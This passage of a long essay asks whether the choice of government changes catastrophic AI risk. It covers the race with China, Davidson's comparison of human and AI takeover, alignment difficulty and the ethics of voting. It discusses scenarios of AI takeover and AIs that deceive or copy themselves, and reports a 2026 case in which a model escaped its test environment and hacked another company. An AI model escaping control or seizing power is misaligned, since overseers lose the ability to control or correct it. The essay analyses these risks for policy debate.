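Democracy might also weaken without a coup. Wiblin interviewed David Duvenaud about a paper on "gradual disempowerment", which argues that people will lose influence once AI can do all their work. Duvenaud compares these people to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly failed to share in the new source of wealth. On this account, a country could keep holding elections while its voters had less and less influence. Keeping the country ahead of China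 would do little to prevent that.

### Whether human takeover could be worse than AI takeover

The argument for a democratic lead usually assumes that human control of the future is better than AI control. Davidson (2025) questions this in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note. He compares a person or small group using AI to take over the world with an AI taking over for itself.

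He expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does, because evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI for honesty and kindness. Developers can also watch an AI's behaviour far more closely than anyone can watch a child's.

But a person or AI that took over the world would not be an average one. If an AI took over, its developers would have failed to make it accept human control, which suggests that they may also have failed to give it good values. Davidson thinks the AI might still have absorbed fairly good values without learning that it should not seize power to pursue them. The people most willing to seize absolute power are likely to be unusually ruthless and self-obsessed. They may also be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely of an AI. He also thinks an AI able to take over would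 probably be competent enough to avoid some disastrous mistakes.

He also gives reasons on the other side. A dictator whose power was completely secure would have less reason to mistreat anyone. Developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness, so a future system might fill the world with activity that has no value to people. On balance, he leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad.

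Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong disputed what it said about both kinds of takeover. One argued that neural networks often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended, and that these goals might not make sense to people. He also thought an AI takeover was much more likely to cause extinction, because hardly any human wants humanity to die out. Life under a tyrant might one day improve, which extinction would rule out.

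Another reader replied that even the worst conquerors needed other people's cooperation, so we can learn little from their behaviour about a ruler who could replace everyone with AI. The first reader answered that most human desires, including cruel ones, involve other people. Neither could cite an example, since nobody has ever held that kind of power.

The chance of recovery is probably the best objection to Davidson, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument for a democratic lead. The objection is weak if AI can make a dictatorship permanent, because people living under it would have little chance of recovering. If recovery remains likely, a Chinese victory would be less catastrophic than Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear, and taking risks to prevent it would be harder to justify.

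### Whether an autocracy would stop sooner

Some people conclude instead that autocracies would handle the risk better. An autocrat who decided that AI had become too dangerous could order a halt without persuading a legislature, defending the order in court or worrying that companies would finance his opponents. Rulers who have spent their lives preventing rivals from gaining power might also be especially reluctant to build something they could not control.

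Some evidence supports the second point. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements on these risks from officials and experts in both countries. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. The director of an AI institute at Tsinghua University compared AI to nuclear technology and suggested that humankind might have been better off never discovering uranium. A national standards committee told companies to be cautious with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Xi Jinping has also recently called for human control of AI.

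Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements that took these dangers seriously, so their search cannot show how common such views are. The same committee's rules also warn about AI-generated content that could incite people to overthrow the socialist system. A government that says it fears losing control of AI may partly fear losing control of its citizens. It could respond by censoring chatbots more strictly while continuing to build more powerful models.

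The power to stop quickly also does not give a ruler good reasons to stop. He could use the same power to silence engineers who wanted to halt, and officials who feared him might hide an accident. A halt would reassure other countries only if they could verify it, which is harder where journalists and whistleblowers face prison. No government of either type has yet halted frontier AI, so the argument that autocracies would do it more easily is mostly speculation, though it is a reason not to assume that an autocracy must be more reckless.

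Trying to stay ahead of China may also make cooperation harder. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, suspects that calling China a grave danger will also make Western publics less willing to negotiate. He suggests talking about what both sides stand to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing still agreed to hold a dialogue on AI later that September, so the rhetoric had not made talks impossible.

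### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner thought that a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to make its systems safe, and Amodei's proposal relies on the same idea. Amodei hopes that slowing down could provide an extra year or two before AI becomes critically dangerous. But he accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

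A lead in AI gives a government time, but that time helps with safety only if the government uses it. Trump rejected a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins". If every government tries only to protect its lead, none of that time goes to safety work. A democratic country can therefore win the race without its lead having improved safety, and whether that happens depends partly on who governs it.

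American companies also compete with one another. A developer that is a year ahead of China but only a month ahead of its nearest American rival will not feel able to pause for a year. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, but admits that some forms of coordination face legal obstacles and would need government support.

The most direct way to end that competition would be a US national project, with the government itself running the race. Barnett and Scher, who base the scenario on Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's writings, list seven things the project would have to do:

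- keep its lead over other countries
- keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists
- avoid war
- overcome any limits on hardware or software
- avoid building AI that escapes control
- turn its advantage in AI into a decisive advantage over everyone else
- prevent a power grab at home

Failure at almost any of these seven tasks could be disastrous. If the project had an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each one, it would succeed at all seven less than half the time. Those figures are only illustrative, and the real chances are surely connected, but they help explain why the two researchers, who think some of the tasks are very difficult, call the project unacceptably dangerous. Their verdict also depends on their pessimism about controlling AI, so someone who thought control would be easy could reasonably judge the project much less harshly.

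Barnett and Scher do not think the alternatives are safe either. Light regulation seems unstable to them, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armed forces, and because companies may openly release models that help terrorists make biological weapons. Countries could instead keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects, but this works only while each side can see and reach the other's projects, and they rate the risk of war as high. They prefer an "off switch", meaning the technical and legal ability to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, followed by an international halt. They admit that the switch and the halt would be difficult to set up, and that the halt might have to last for decades.

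Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the United States should have a national project, but suggests ways to make one less dangerous. She agrees that stopping autocracies from dominating the world with AI is essential, but wants the project's leaders to be able to abandon the race if they find they cannot make the systems safe, because uncontrolled AI would be dangerous wherever it was built. Under her proposals, both technical staff and leaders could order an emergency pause, Congress would give an expert board binding authority over major decisions, and a separate team would develop ways to verify an international agreement. These measures would probably help, but a president determined to win the race would have strong reasons to weaken them.

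A simple calculation shows how the fear of losing control and the fear of a foreign dictatorship can conflict. Suppose that without a race democracies have a 60% chance of building the decisive systems first, and that racing raises this to 90%. If people keep control of the AI, assume a 50% chance of permanent tyranny when an autocracy gets there first and a 10% chance when a democracy does. Let r be the chance of losing control in a race, and let it be 10% without one. The chance of either catastrophe is then

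no race: 0.10 + 0.90 × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 33.4%

race: r + (1 − r) × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5).

On these invented numbers, racing is the safer choice only if r is below about 23%. If the chance that a victorious democracy becomes a permanent tyranny is 30% instead of 10%, the limit falls to about 18%. The worse democracies are at preventing tyranny at home, the less risk it makes sense to take to keep them ahead. The calculation leaves out war, which would count further against racing, and treats the two catastrophes as equally bad, which Davidson and his critics would both dispute.

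The two fears do not always lead to opposite policies. Export controls might preserve a democratic lead while companies slow down, although they could also make China less willing to cooperate. Letting only a few trusted people use the best models might prevent misuse and theft, but it would give those people the monopoly that makes a coup easier. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and government before anyone knew whether it was safe, so preventing coups would also remove one way of losing control of AI.

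## The view that technology, companies and competition matter more than officeholders

Whoever governs when transformative AI arrives will face the same technology, companies and foreign rivals. Some people conclude that the risk of catastrophe would be much the same under any realistic government. The argument applies to types of government as well as to parties, since China's leaders also have companies to manage and a rival to fear.

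Four arguments support this view. Companies know far more about AI than officials do, and they make the daily decisions. Rivalry between companies and with China pushes every government to move faster, while accidents and public alarm push them all towards restraint. Finally, alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, may be easy or hard regardless of who is president.

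### Shared goals in 2024

Hammond and the volunteers who campaigned for Harris both thought a great deal depended on the 2024 election, but other observers expected similar policies from either candidate on the main points. According to Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024), published the day before the vote, security concerns, the technology industry's aims and competition with China would heavily influence either president. Trump's first administration had already announced research funding, national AI institutes and guidance on federal use of AI, much as Biden's did later.

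According to Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* (2024), the next president was almost certain to keep using export controls on chips against China, whichever party won. Biden's executive order on AI paid more attention to risk than Trump's two orders had, but the magazine attributed this partly to timing. Trump issued his orders in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT, and Biden issued his in 2023. Comparing the orders may therefore overstate how much the parties differed on AI risk.

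The day after the election, Wood (2024) wrote in *A bump on the road* that at the macro level "arguably nothing fundamental changes". In his view, powerful leaders still had to understand that restraining dangerous AI was in their own interest, and an agreement still had to start with the United States and China. Politicians with opposed philosophies had negotiated over nuclear proliferation and biological weapons, and he expected a shared threat to lead such opponents to negotiate again.

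None of these writers claimed that the election made no difference. Scientific American devoted most of its article to the candidates' disagreements, and an expert it interviewed warned that the government would lose oversight of frontier models if Trump cancelled Biden's order. Chatham House doubted that Trump could rally allies as well as Harris could. Wood accepted that Trump would bring new complications. Even if the tasks Wood listed are the same under any president, the chance of completing them may depend on who is president.

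### What companies know

A developer's staff choose how to train a model, which dangers to test for and when the results are good enough for release. Officials usually find out later, and often know only what the company tells them. Electing a different president does little to change who makes these choices or how much officials know about them.

Even the Biden administration relied heavily on the companies. It told them to send safety reports to the Department of Commerce, which its secretary, Gina Raimondo, had noted was "not a regulator". The Department of Homeland Security's 22-member AI advisory board included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. Chatham House called industry the "pivotal force" in American AI and expected it to remain so under Harris, because a deadlocked Congress would probably not create new legal powers.

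People in the technology industry disagree about regulation. Biden courted executives who had spoken in favour of it, while Musk and Andreessen backed Trump's plans to minimise it. Business may influence every president, but each president has some choice about which businesspeople to listen to. A government also does not need to know how to train a model to demand an independent test of one, provided it has the legal power.

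Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives each side some support. He describes several situations that differ in how much political will exists and how much time it secures for safety work:

- strong international cooperation provides about ten years
- the US government secures one to three years
- a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months
- a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power
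- almost nobody makes a dedicated effort

He thinks people should mainly work on the company lead and the small team, which makes the companies' staff and leaders very important. Yet he put the risk of AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and 75% with almost no effort. He has since raised the lower figure to about 19%, which still leaves a very large gap. These are one researcher's guesses, and no election offers a choice between the two extremes. Still, only governments could provide the longer periods, so their choices could matter a lot even if companies do all the technical work.

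### Rivalry and speed

A company that pauses may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, and a president who slows the whole American industry may help China. A cautious president faces this problem as much as a reckless one, and has respectable reasons to keep going. In her debate with Trump, Harris called for investment in American technology "so that we win the race on AI".

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, take this much further. (This is Matthew Barnett, not Scher's co-author.) They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which people can delay with barriers but not stop. They point out that inventors often make the same discovery independently as soon as it becomes possible. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to produce aluminium, and in 1876 lawyers for Alexander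 Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. When Cortés reached Mexico, he found irrigation, professional armies and a tax bureaucracy in a civilisation that had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years.

One objection is that countries have restricted nuclear power and human cloning. The three reply that nuclear power had substitutes, such as coal and gas, and that cloning would take many decades to give anyone an advantage. They think nuclear weapons are a better comparison. These had no substitute, so many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. AI could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so they expect any country that refuses it to fall far behind.

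Barnett and two colleagues founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job there. That is a reason to check their argument carefully. It shows less about catastrophic risk than the essay's title suggests, because they accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology. A two-year delay is trivial on the timescale of civilisations, but it might double the time available for safety research.

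In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, Drago rejects the idea that technology determines everything and argues that people can develop some technologies ahead of others. That would be enough to affect safety if governments or companies developed ways to control AI before the most dangerous systems. The history of inventions doesn't rule this out. Two people filed papers for the telephone on the same day, which shows that neither was indispensable. It doesn't show that governments were unable to change how people used the telephone, or to pay for some other invention first.

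A president facing competition from China could also choose whether to race it, restrict its access to chips or negotiate with it. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that Trump was more willing than Biden to make a deal with China. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposes a US–China agreement that each side could verify. Two presidents under the same pressure might well differ over whether to sign such an agreement.

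### Alarm and restraint

Governments often tighten the rules for a technology after accidents, as they did for aviation after crashes and for nuclear power after Three Mile Island. If AI follows this pattern, the timing and seriousness of the first accidents may matter more than who is in office.

Ball thinks a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the public is supposed to have an impulse and the government is supposed to respond. When he worked in the White House, he found that it was very hard for the American government to be anything else. As Wiblin summarises the interview, Ball expects near-term political and economic incentives to drive AI policy more than long-term risk does.

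Ball predicts waiting and also defends it. Nobody yet knows what the technology will look like, so he fears that premature rules would lock the country into a bad arrangement. His example is an AI that can learn new skills on the job. Engineers might achieve this by letting a model read far more text at once, in which case existing rules might need little change. Or they might build a model that permanently alters itself as it learns, which would bring different risks. He makes an exception for dangers that are already well understood. For instance, he approves of government standards for new encryption because quantum computers could break the existing kind.

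Ball's views changed as the technology did. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, but the abilities of OpenAI's o1 model persuaded him that some dangers were closer than he had thought. This was partly why he supported a less ambitious successor, SB 53, in 2025. His example shows that evidence can persuade even a sceptic of regulation who helped to write a Republican president's AI policy. Ball now has a commercial interest in the subject. He announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he would build a policy team at OpenAI, but he gave the earlier interview before that.

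Even if every government reacts, some may react sooner and better than others, as happened with Covid-19. Officials also have to decide what an accident means. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo saw this as an early version of the failures he expects from more ambitious systems, but a government could treat it as an ordinary security breach.

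Ball's interviewer objected that if a government waits for a problem to become clear, it may not have time to build the institutions it needs. This objection is serious if humanity might not recover from the first large accident. Ball thinks an AI is unlikely to turn against humanity, so waiting seems less risky on his view. Somebody who thinks it likely has much more reason to care whether the next president would act early.

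The argument from rivalry is also in tension with the argument from alarm. If competition pushes a president to go faster while a frightened public pushes for slowing down, the president still has to choose, and different presidents may choose differently.

### How hard alignment is

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three possibilities. In the optimistic one, existing safety techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build it. The company was explaining when its research would be useful, but how much a government can help also depends on which possibility is true.

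Suppose a careful government would secure 24 months for safety work before developers build a system capable of taking over, and its careless rival would secure 6 (both numbers are invented). Suppose also that developers keep control if they finish the work in time and lose it otherwise.

| Invented case | Work needed | Careful government (24 months) | Careless government (6 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
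| Easy | 3 months | People keep control | People keep control |
| In between | 12 months | People keep control | People lose control |
| Nearly impossible | 50 years | People lose control | People lose control |

Political control determines the result only when alignment is neither easy nor nearly impossible. Since nobody knows how much work alignment needs, choosing the careful government changes the risk by the probability that the work takes more than 6 months but no more than 24. Someone who puts that probability at 20% should think the choice changes the risk by 20 percentage points, and someone who puts it at 2% should think the change is two points.

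The best reply to the claim that common pressures make all governments similar is that small differences can still matter if the margin between safety and catastrophe is narrow. If the work needed to prevent a catastrophe takes 12 months, a government that secures 13 months for it succeeds and one that secures 11 fails.

The table assumes that somebody builds the dangerous system in every case. If alignment is nearly impossible, the only protection is not to build the system, and a lasting halt would almost certainly need governments to enforce it. If the careful government had a 5% chance of achieving a halt and its rival had a 1% chance, the choice between them would change the risk by four percentage points even in the worst case. The effect disappears only if no realistic government would halt development.

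People disagree about which case is real. In 2023 Anthropic declined to choose, and warned that a pessimistic situation might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. The founder of Resolution, a new research nonprofit, told Reed (2026) that the leading companies have broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence, and that these could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the current race continues, but none of these views rules out the middle case.

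### Seizure of power and war

If alignment turns out to be easy, an AI will do what its controllers want, which may include abolishing elections. Solving alignment could therefore make it easier to seize power. Anthropic expected that if safety failures were unlikely, shifts of power and other disruption to society would be among the largest remaining dangers.

In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technological determinist says this belief is why AI is worrying, because citizens whose work the government no longer needs would depend on the kindness of their rulers. Someone can believe that full automation is inevitable and still care a great deal about who is in power when it happens.

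Politics can also still influence war. Ball thinks AI may one day plan military operations far better than people do, but that whether to enter a conflict, when to de-escalate and what to aim for are human decisions that belong to politics. Competition might give the United States and China equally powerful weapons no matter who governed either country, but a leader would still have to order their use.

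## The view that the argument should carry little weight in political decisions

A person can accept that leaders will make important decisions about AI, and even that who governs has a large effect, and still think this should have little influence on how anyone votes, donates or campaigns. People who hold this view doubt that a citizen can know enough to act on it, or they think she has better reasons for her political choices.

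### Nobody can tell which government is safer

The most radical objection runs as follows:

1. AI risk is a reason to support a candidate only if we have grounds for thinking that candidate safer.
2. There are serious arguments that each candidate would be safer, and no agreed way to weigh them.
3. So AI risk is not a reason to support either.

This is a political version of a problem that James Lenman raised in 2000 against consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. If a doctor saved a pregnant woman many centuries ago and Hitler was her descendant, the doctor could not have known that this would happen. Most acts have similarly unforeseeable consequences, because even small ones change which people later exist. One step of the argument in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) is that if consequentialism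 is true, we can hardly tell whether even Hitler acted wrongly.

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves rejects two easy answers to Lenman. The first is that the effects of an act fade over time. But helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which child a couple conceives, and that child's whole life is then an effect of the help. The second is that good and bad effects cancel out. But if an act has n independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of n, so a million effects will typically leave the total hundreds away from zero.

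Greaves's own answer relies on expected rather than actual consequences. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. We should give the two stories equal probability, so they cancel out when we compare the expected consequences of helping and not helping. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

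This relies on a principle of indifference, under which we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no evidence favouring any of them. Applied without limits, the principle leads to contradictions. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, the chance that it is red seems to be a half if you list the possibilities as red and not red, but one in ten if you list ten colours. Greaves thinks some restricted version of the principle must be right, though nobody has worked out exactly which.

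In complex cluelessness, by contrast, we have some reasons to think that one act would have systematically better long-run effects, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. Saving children probably changes the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we cannot assume they are equally strong.

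An election involves both simple and complex cluelessness. A new president's motorcade will hold up traffic and change who meets whom, but we can ignore effects of that kind. We can't ignore the president's effect on AI in the same way. In 2024 the volunteers for Harris worried that a war would absorb the country's attention at a critical time. A reader replied that war makes drastic laws easier to pass, and gave the example of the US government nationalising the railways during the First World War. He also thought that a less democratic America might find it easier to restrain AI, because fear of voters had stopped legislators from taxing petrol heavily. Another reader asked whether an obedient AI controlled by an authoritarian state might cause suffering on a vast scale. Nobody could say that these considerations cancel out, so choosing a government is a case of complex cluelessness. Greaves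 lists decisions about war and taxes as examples of it.

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, rejects Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases of cluelessness and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. If Yim is right, the problem affects a decision to help someone across the road as well as a decision about whom to elect.

How much complex cluelessness matters depends on how we describe a person's uncertainty. Let s be the probability that party A is the safer one, and suppose the choice changes the risk by the same amount d whichever party is safer. The expected benefit of choosing A is then

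s × d − (1 − s) × d = (2s − 1) × d.

A voter who is 60% confident in A should give AI risk a fifth of the weight she would give it if she were certain. But perhaps no single probability is justified. Greaves explores the idea that a reasonable person may have to hold a range of probabilities at once. If the range for s runs from 40% to 60%, the expected benefit runs from −0.2d to +0.2d, and AI risk no longer favours either party. Greaves doesn't insist on this, and allows that someone who settles on a single probability may be right.

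In an essay also titled *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) takes the problem much further. He argues that to prefer an act for the good of everyone, we need some reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, who could add up all its consequences, would prefer it too. He thinks our understanding of the distant future is far too coarse to give us such a reason for any act. He also denies that the considerations we haven't thought of will cancel out, since discovering one of them would change what we should expect of the rest.

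One critic answered that a beginner at chess has no idea what a grandmaster would play, but still has good reason to defend his king. DiGiovanni accepts that we can trust our judgement on familiar problems, where we understand how things work and have often succeeded before. He denies that we have either advantage when we try to improve the whole future.

The best reply is that a voter can try to judge which government is less likely to preside over a catastrophe in the next ten years without knowing what would happen in the million years afterwards. This narrower question is still hard, but it is closer to ordinary political forecasting. She can be fairly confident in her answer if the same candidate looks better on most of the routes to catastrophe.

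People also face complex cluelessness everywhere. They choose careers, have children and vote on taxes without knowing the long-run effects, and Greaves says that being paralysed by every such decision would border on mental illness. To be consistent, someone who ignores AI because its long-run effects are unclear should also ignore the long-run effects of wars and taxes.

### People find that AI risk favours their own party

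Suppose nearly everyone who compares the candidates on AI risk concludes that the one from the party they already supported is safer. Supporters of opposing parties can't both be right, so at least one side has failed to reach the truth from the evidence. A listener who can't tell which side that is has little reason to trust either.

There is good evidence that politics can distort reasoning of this sort. In 2013 Dan Kahan and three colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans a small table of numbers to interpret. Some people read that the numbers came from a skin cream trial, and others that they showed whether crime fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did much better than others on the skin cream version. On the handgun version, their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Replications have had mixed results on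 whether skilled people are more biased than others, but skill doesn't seem to offer much protection against bias.

The people who make the argument from AI risk are also politically unrepresentative. In effective altruists' own surveys, around seven in ten place themselves on the left or centre-left, and only a few per cent on the right. Hammond said that effective altruists trusted a Democratic administration with AI partly because most of them were Democrats. But his own conclusions favoured one side just as consistently. He judged Trump better on medicine, housing, taxes and AI, and conceded only that immigration was the hardest area in which to make the case. One of Trump's defenders in the discussion admitted that his long reply might contain some confirmation bias. The volunteers' essay estimated that Trump was the more dangerous candidate, and one reader said he could easily believe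 the reverse.

None of this proves that they reasoned badly. A voter who opposes a candidate because he is reckless will naturally also think him dangerous in an AI crisis, and she can properly use the same evidence for both judgments. People with different beliefs can also interpret the same new evidence differently without being biased.

A biased analyst can still be right. Her conclusion is less informative, but one can correct for that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would declare her own party safer 90% of the time when it is safer, and 70% of the time when it isn't. If we begin undecided, hearing her endorse her own party should make us 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%, confident that it is safer. If she endorses the other party, we should be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, confident that she is right. By the formula above, her endorsement of the other party deserves four times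 the weight. It makes sense to pay special attention to people whose views on AI conflict with their politics, and to be wary of one's own conclusion when it is convenient.

### A tiny chance of affecting an enormous stake

Suppose, again for illustration, that a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and that the safer candidate would lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Her vote then has a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction. That chance is worth eight lives on average if she counts only the eight billion people now alive, and ten million if she also counts ten thousand trillion people who might live in the future.

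Many people find this alarming:

1. If a tiny chance of affecting an enormous stake can outweigh any ordinary good, then a candidate's corruption, cruelty or economic policy will hardly ever matter beside AI.
2. But these things plainly do matter.
3. So the tiny chance should not have that much weight.

Philosophers call the view being criticized fanaticism. It holds that a gamble with any probability of success above zero is better than any guaranteed good, if the prize is large enough.

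Hayden Wilkinson defended this view in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). One of his arguments starts from the premise that most people would accept a very slightly lower chance of success in return for a vastly larger prize. Suppose each step lowers the chance by a thousandth of its value and makes the prize many times larger. After about 21,000 steps, the chance is one in a billion. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say that at some step even an enormous increase in the prize could not make up for a minute loss of probability, or else deny that "better than" carries over from step to step. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on things they cannot affect, such as how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley.

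Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that a rational person may treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. This lets ordinary goods keep their weight in decisions, but if ten million voters each treat their own chance of deciding an election as zero, they all ignore a consideration that might matter a great deal to them collectively. It is also hard to say where the threshold should be. Tarsney, in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism in all cases conflicts with some very plausible principles, including that preferences should not be circular.

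A voter probably doesn't need to settle this dispute. People respond sensibly to small probabilities all the time. It isn't fanatical to wear a seat belt, even though the risk of death on a ten-mile drive in America is very roughly one in ten million. More importantly, the chance of deciding the election applies to every reason for preferring a candidate. A vote for better hospitals also does nothing unless it is decisive. The tiny chance therefore affects whether voting is worth the trouble, but not which candidate to choose.

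In the remaining comparison, between two governments, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million present lives on average, while an excellent health policy might save 100,000. AI dominates because the estimated difference between the governments is a full percentage point, which is not a tiny probability by anyone's standard. If the true difference were a thousandth of a point, AI would be worth 80,000 lives and the two issues would matter about equally. Someone who doubts that AI should decide her vote would therefore do better to question the estimate than to object to fanaticism.

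The complaint is fair when people use the size of the future to make up for a very weak estimate. With ten thousand trillion future people at stake, even a one in a trillion difference in risk is worth 10,000 lives. Nobody can estimate the effect of an election that finely, and an argument that relies on differences that small could support almost any candidate.

### Citizens have other duties

Voting also affects people who are alive now, and many voters think they have particular obligations to those people. A government may imprison the innocent, deport families or cut off medical aid. A citizen who supports such a government because of AI sacrifices other people's rights or lives for a benefit that may never arrive. On this view, she should first ask whether the candidates are just, and consider AI only if they are about equally just.

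Even people who judge politics purely by its consequences may find AI too narrow a basis for political decisions. One reader criticised Hammond for leaving out factory farming and saying little about global health. The reader thought PEPFAR, George W. Bush's programme against HIV, had arguably mattered more than the Iraq War because of the lives it saved.

Jason Brennan argues in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011) that citizens have no duty to vote, but that those who do must have good grounds for believing their choice will serve the common good. Otherwise they should abstain, because bad votes add up to bad government much as exhaust fumes add up to smog. Brennan would not object to a voter's wish to prevent a catastrophe that threatens everyone, but he would ask whether she knows enough to say which candidate would prevent it.

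Michael Huemer is more pessimistic. In *In Praise of Passivity* (2012), he argues that voters, activists and leaders mostly don't understand society well enough to fix it, and that even experts predict badly. He compares them to the well-meaning doctors of earlier centuries who bled their patients and often left them worse off. He concludes that it is often better to stop trying to solve social problems, because uninformed interventions are likely to do harm.

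The opposing argument is that a vote is a small share of power over other people, so a voter should use it for the benefit of everyone it affects, including children and foreigners who have no vote. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in 2007 that voting for the general good can be worthwhile even in a very large electorate, because although each vote is less likely to be decisive as a country grows, a decisive vote benefits more people. Preventing a catastrophe is among the most general goods, and people's rights can be protected only if they survive.

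Huemer's advice is also harder to follow in an election than in medicine. A doctor can leave the patient alone, but somebody will become president whether or not a particular citizen votes, and if careful people abstain, the choice is left to less careful people. And it isn't clear what leaving things alone would mean for AI, since building machines that can replace most workers is an untested intervention in everybody's life, while halting development is an intervention in an industry. Huemer's warning is more persuasive against a detailed scheme of regulation than against having a view about the next president.

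Rights are the more serious obstacle. Hammond, who doesn't think utilitarianism is a complete moral theory, proposed being fairly utilitarian about questions that concern the whole system, such as how to run an economy, and relying on duty and virtue in daily life. Voting seems to belong in the first category, but lying for a candidate does not. Many people who believe in rights also accept that a large enough disaster can override them. They would weigh AI risk against injustice, but they would want much better evidence than a guess before giving the risk priority. They have a further reason for caution, because a government willing to violate rights at home may be the kind that would misuse powerful AI.

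### Informing whoever wins

A practical objection is that campaigning may be a poor use of effort. One person's effort is very unlikely to change who wins, and it may help the wrong candidate. Whichever party wins will make decisions about AI and will need good evidence to make them well. On this view, people worried about AI should spend their time and money informing the winner.

One encouraging example is a set of kidney reforms in Trump's first term, which Hammond credited partly to Waitlist Zero, an advocacy group with ties to effective altruism. The group worked with conservative lawyers at the health department to help secure payments for living donors' expenses and more support for dialysis at home. Another example is Dean Ball's change of mind after OpenAI released its o1 model.

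The president may not be the best person to approach. In an exchange about the 2024 candidates, one commenter argued that specialists in the agencies and lobbies have most of the knowledge of policy, and that rich interests have competed for the president's attention for generations. Officials below him are easier to reach and may have more influence over a particular rule. The other participant replied that the president still has more power than any other individual, and that people worried about AI safety seemed to have influenced Biden's executive order. But the first commenter thought Washington was very good at making people feel involved, and that an agency could ignore a paragraph it did not want to enforce.

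A rough calculation suggests when informing the next administration is better than donating to a campaign. The volunteers for Harris guessed that $10 million of well-spent donations would raise her chance of winning by about 0.16 percentage points, and that her winning would lower the risk by five points if AGI arrived by 2032. Together, these guesses imply that the donations would lower the risk by 0.008 points in that case. Suppose the same sum, spent on briefing the next administration, could lead to one decision that lowers the risk by one point. The briefings would be the better investment if they had more than a 0.8% chance of producing that decision.

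But some leaders are much harder to inform than others. Gary Cohn, who headed the National Economic Council in Trump's first term, reportedly complained that the president wouldn't read anything and got up halfway through meetings with world leaders because he was bored. If briefings would succeed 3% of the time with one candidate and never with the other, their average chance of success in an even race is 1.5%, which still looks better than campaigning. But if the second candidate wins, that chance falls to zero. The harder one candidate is to inform, the more it matters who wins, and the less sense it makes to wait and brief the winner.

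Even an unreceptive president has officials who read, as the economists who wrote the 2019 vaccine report showed, so the chance of persuading the administration is probably not zero. A donor who waits until after the election to give also knows whom she has to persuade and cannot have backed the wrong candidate. This is a good argument about donations and careers, but it has little bearing on voting, which takes about an hour and leaves plenty of time for writing briefings.

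### Less weight or no weight

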